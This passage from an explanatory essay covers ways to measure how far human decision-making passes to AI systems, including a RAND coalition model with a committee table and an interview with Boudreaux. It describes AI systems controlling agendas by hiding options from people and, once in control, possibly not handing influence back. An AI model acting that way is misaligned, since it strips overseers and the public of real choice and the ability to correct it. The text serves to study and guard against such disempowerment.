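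An index is easier to report than its separate indicators, and researchers can trace a change in it back to those indicators. Yount and colleagues note that the agriculture index has two sub-indices and 12 indicators. But if the wording of one indicator changes, values of the whole index from before and after the change are not directly comparable. A gain on one indicator can also cancel a loss on another. The indicators may be poor, too. Yount and colleagues concluded that the developers could shorten the questionnaire, since some sets of questions added no precision.

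Researchers tracking the effects of AI should rely mainly on the separate series and use the index, calculated from the same people's answers, as a supplement. Software will make some questions obsolete sooner than others, and with separate series researchers can replace one without losing the rest.

### Who is needed for a decision to pass

The formal model by Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, concerns groups instead of individuals. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

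In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are enough, which gives ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the coalitions change as follows:

| Humans | AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

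With three humans left, the humans can pass a motion on their own and the AI systems cannot. After one more human is replaced, the AI systems can pass a motion on their own and the humans cannot. The smallest coalition that can pass a motion has three members throughout, so the change is visible only in who those members are.

Data on individual people could miss the decline completely. On a five-member committee where AI systems have taken three seats, the two remaining human members still read the papers, understand them and have one vote each, as they always did. Surveys or tests of these two might show no change, yet together they can no longer pass anything without an AI system's vote.

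A count of coalitions does not show how people use their votes. If Ben sat on the committee and approved everything without reading it, the count would give him as much power as a careful member. Dev is the only person who can cancel his assistant, so formally he still has the final say over his money.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI systems handle. These trends would be more informative about people like Ben, though overrides can become rarer because recommendations improve or because people stop reading them. He considers agenda control, in which an AI system determines which options people see, the most subtle way to lose agency. It is "practically invisible" because people never learn about the options it excludes,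 which also makes it hard to detect by surveying people like Carla.

According to Boudreaux, a group might be unable to recover its influence because AI systems in control might not give it back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing the systems from many institutions would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, and to keep the expertise this would require. A benefits office could have its staff decide one week's claims each year without the AI system, then record how many they finished and how many of their decisions were upheld on appeal.
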